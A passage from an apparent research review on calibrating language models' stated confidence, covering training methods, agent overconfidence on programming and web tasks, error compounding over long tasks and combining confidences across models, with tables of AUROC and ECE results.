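| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 79.3% | 0.490 | 0.660 | 0.445 | 0.671 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 88.3% | 0.611 | 0.756 | 0.364 | 0.132 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 89.5% | 0.654 | 0.722 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

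Discrimination improved in five of the six models, but calibration improved in only three. Qwen-3-8B got 89.5% of the problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of its ECE of 0.364, and the rest must come from confidence that was too low. On MATH, where training had improved its ECE from 0.196 to 0.131, it had solved only half of the problems, and its confidence may not have risen enough when the problems became easier. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar split when P(IK), trained on trivia, ranked arithmetic problems well but gave them inaccurate probabilities.

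GSM8K also tests maths, whereas Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on maths and tested them on six sets of factual and complex reasoning questions. Their method extends Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward. The model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. When the answer is right, the reward penalises a gap between the two, and when it is wrong, the reward also penalises confidence in the reasoning. The table includes a separate estimator that learned from answers marked right or wrong to predict when a model trained only for correctness would be right.

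| Model and method | AUROC, maths | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, maths | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate estimator | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
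| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, separate estimator | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC removed two-thirds of the calibration error on new tasks, but discrimination stayed close to chance. The model's Brier score on these tasks was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. The training seems mainly to have lowered its confidence to a more suitable level. Qwen3-8B did better, with a Brier score of 0.23 and some discrimination. The separate estimator discriminated well in maths and poorly elsewhere, as one would expect if it had learned the model's track record in maths.

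*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) avoids the need for transfer by continuing to train the model as the subject changes. Its method, SECL, detects a shift in the incoming questions and then trains on a burst of 50. For each question, a frozen copy of the original model generates an answer, a stated confidence and some wrong alternatives. SECL computes P(True) for the answer and adjusts it using the alternatives. If the stated confidence is far enough from the result, SECL trains the model to state a confidence closer to it. Across four small models and four sets of questions, SECL reduced ECE by 56–78% while training on only 6–26% of the questions.

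SECL uses no marked answers, so it cannot guarantee better calibration. It trains the model's stated confidence towards P(True), which helps when P(True) is the better calibrated of the two. Hedna needed marked answers to establish that P(True) was better calibrated. The thesis also reports that the quality of P(True) limits the gain, that calibration improves more in some subjects than in others, and that better calibration can reduce discrimination. A model that strongly favours a false answer may also give it a high P(True), and SECL would then train the stated confidence in the wrong direction.

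### Training needs examples of low confidence

A training method can also fail because very few of its training examples have low confidence targets. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one attempt the confidence level that would otherwise take ten sampled answers to estimate. Each trivia question got a target ranging from 5% if none of the ten samples was correct to 95% if all were. The targets measure how often the samples match an answer key rather than how often they agree with each other, so ten identical wrong answers would get a target of 5%.

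The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%, and the model learned to give 95% almost every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, so the experiment failed under the registered rules.

After seeing the first result, Cacioli decided to repeat the experiment with all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a model trained on the same targets in shuffled order. The model rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22% of those it rated at 5%, so the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were far too extreme.

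On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose, from 54% to 77%, but the 2,000 trivia questions used in training are very unlikely to have taught the model enough to explain that gain. A change in how the model formats its answers may have contributed to both increases, and Cacioli treats the improvement from training as exploratory.

Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem without any filter. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so it rarely gets the chance to reinforce a low rating. If π is the probability that the model states a particular confidence, the push towards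 that confidence is

π × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. The average Brier penalty is then 0.54 if the model states 95% confidence and 0.24 if it states 40%. If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% in the other one, training pushes it towards 40% with a strength of 0.003. If it states each figure half the time, the push is 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

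After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on an equal number of examples at each confidence level. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one, which averages 40% across all its responses. The extra stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, in tests that included maths and general reasoning.

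### How small errors add up

In a task of many steps, a small error in confidence about each step can become a large error about the whole task. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 98% per step, a model completes 50 steps 36% of the time. If it estimates its rate at 99%, it will forecast 61%, so an error of one percentage point per step becomes about 24 points for the whole task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also starts by assuming that steps are independent and have a constant success rate, but notes that real models' accuracy changes during a task and that they may correct their mistakes.

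A second layer of self-assessment, the model's uncertainty about its own accuracy, changes forecasts for long tasks. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to its accuracy per step being 97% or 99% throughout a task. For a forecast about one step, only the average of 98% matters. For 50 steps, the model should average the two chances of finishing, 22% and 61%, which gives about 41%. If it averaged the two accuracies first, it would wrongly forecast 36%.

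### What agents expect before, during and after a task

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by editing files and running programs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Fresh copies of each model then estimated the chance of success from the task alone, from part of the attempt, or from the finished code. The table shows their average estimates.

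| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The models' confidence fell during the attempts, but the drop was almost no help in predicting which attempts would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. After seeing the finished code, GPT and Claude raised their estimates close to their starting level or above it, but the models' estimates separated successes from failures no better than before the attempt (AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 after, 0.53 to 0.64 before).

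Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a list an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still omit the field from the results. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates equally for good and bad code. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for bad code, but 100 tasks were too few to show that this difference was reliable.

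An agent's confidence can also rise as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a forecast after every tool call on an easier set of programming tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The direction may differ from Kaddour and colleagues' result because these agents judged their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used separate reviewers and prompted them to look for signs of confusion. The reasoning models did no better than the others, despite their advantage on single questions.

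Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs, one at a time, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the jobs, which raised its profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. The models that learned became more cautious, but they still forecast success more than half the time, and most became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

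Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), forecasts made before command-line tasks were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, they were too high by 15 and 41 points. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had models read the logs of their own long engineering runs and forecast their scores on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. When the hidden cases were deliberately different from those the models had worked with, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), changing the reasoning setting had virtually no effect on overconfidence.

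Information from an attempt sometimes helps models assess themselves. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act on their surroundings. Their forecasts fell towards the actual result as they worked, and their judgements afterwards were more accurate than their initial forecasts. But their confidence in those judgements also rose, leaving an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.09 and 0.35.

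In *AgentTime* (2026), three agents were usually pessimistic about how long a task would take. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time in 83% of its forecasts, GPT-6 Astra in 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 63%.

### Why early confidence predicts so little

In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70.

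Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when a new combination of clues led it to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. The earlier ratings concerned searches that no longer mattered. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. The researchers recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway.

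The final ratings were much better here than in the programming tests. An agent that finds a candidate answer can check it against each clue in the question, whereas code that looks right may still fail tests the agent hasn't seen. Self-correction also depended on how easily a model could check its answer.

Training can make early confidence more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B in text-based games and a simulated web shop, scoring its confidence at each step against the final result of the attempt. In recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79–0.86, so part of the improvement could come from tracking how long an attempt had lasted. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had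 AUROCs of 0.63–0.81.

When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. However, the agent had learned more about which tasks were hard for it than about whether the current attempt was going wrong. Its confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. But when Hathidara removed the effect of task difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, the agent's confidence was much less able to distinguish them.

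### Combining confidence from two models

Many systems give the same question to several models, which raises the problem of how to combine their confidences. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied pairs of models that answer separately, read each other's reasoning and answer again. For each model, the system keeps the second answer only if confidence has risen by more than a learned threshold. If the two remaining answers agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, and the evidence behind them is independent, the combined confidence is

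c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Two confidences of 80% then give 94%. As with repeated checks, this is too high if the two models share evidence, and the researchers found that the formula was overconfident. They corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount w. With w at 0.5, two copies of the same 80% confidence give 80%. The discount improves calibration without changing which answers rank highest.

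Across 30 pairs of models and five sets of questions, their method ranked the system's answers more reliably than a single model or an ordinary debate did. But they fitted the discount on marked answers, and the right discount for a new subject depends on how far the models share errors there. Models can share many errors. On Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, the forecasts that all three models made beforehand fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these unanimous forecasts were correct.

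### A test of real transfer

A convincing test would use questions on which the consistency of a model's answers doesn't indicate whether they are correct. Researchers would train the model's confidence in some subjects, then collect questions from subjects far from the training data that it answers the same way in all 20 attempts. They would pair each question it consistently gets wrong with one it consistently gets right that is equally hard for other models.

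If the model's confidence depended only on consistency and general difficulty, its AUROC on these pairs would be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC, without any marked answers from the new subjects, would mean that the model had learned to detect some of the wrong answers it gives consistently and could do so outside its training. The researchers would also have to check average confidence on an ordinary sample of questions. If accuracy fell from 80% in the old subjects to 50% in the new ones, average confidence should fall by about 30 points.

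For long tasks, researchers could train an agent on web shopping and test it on programming, using hidden tests to check whether each attempt succeeded. Following Hathidara, they would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. If the agent's confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, the agent could stop a failing attempt early. If its confidence distinguished only easy tasks from hard ones, it would help users decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to interrupt it.
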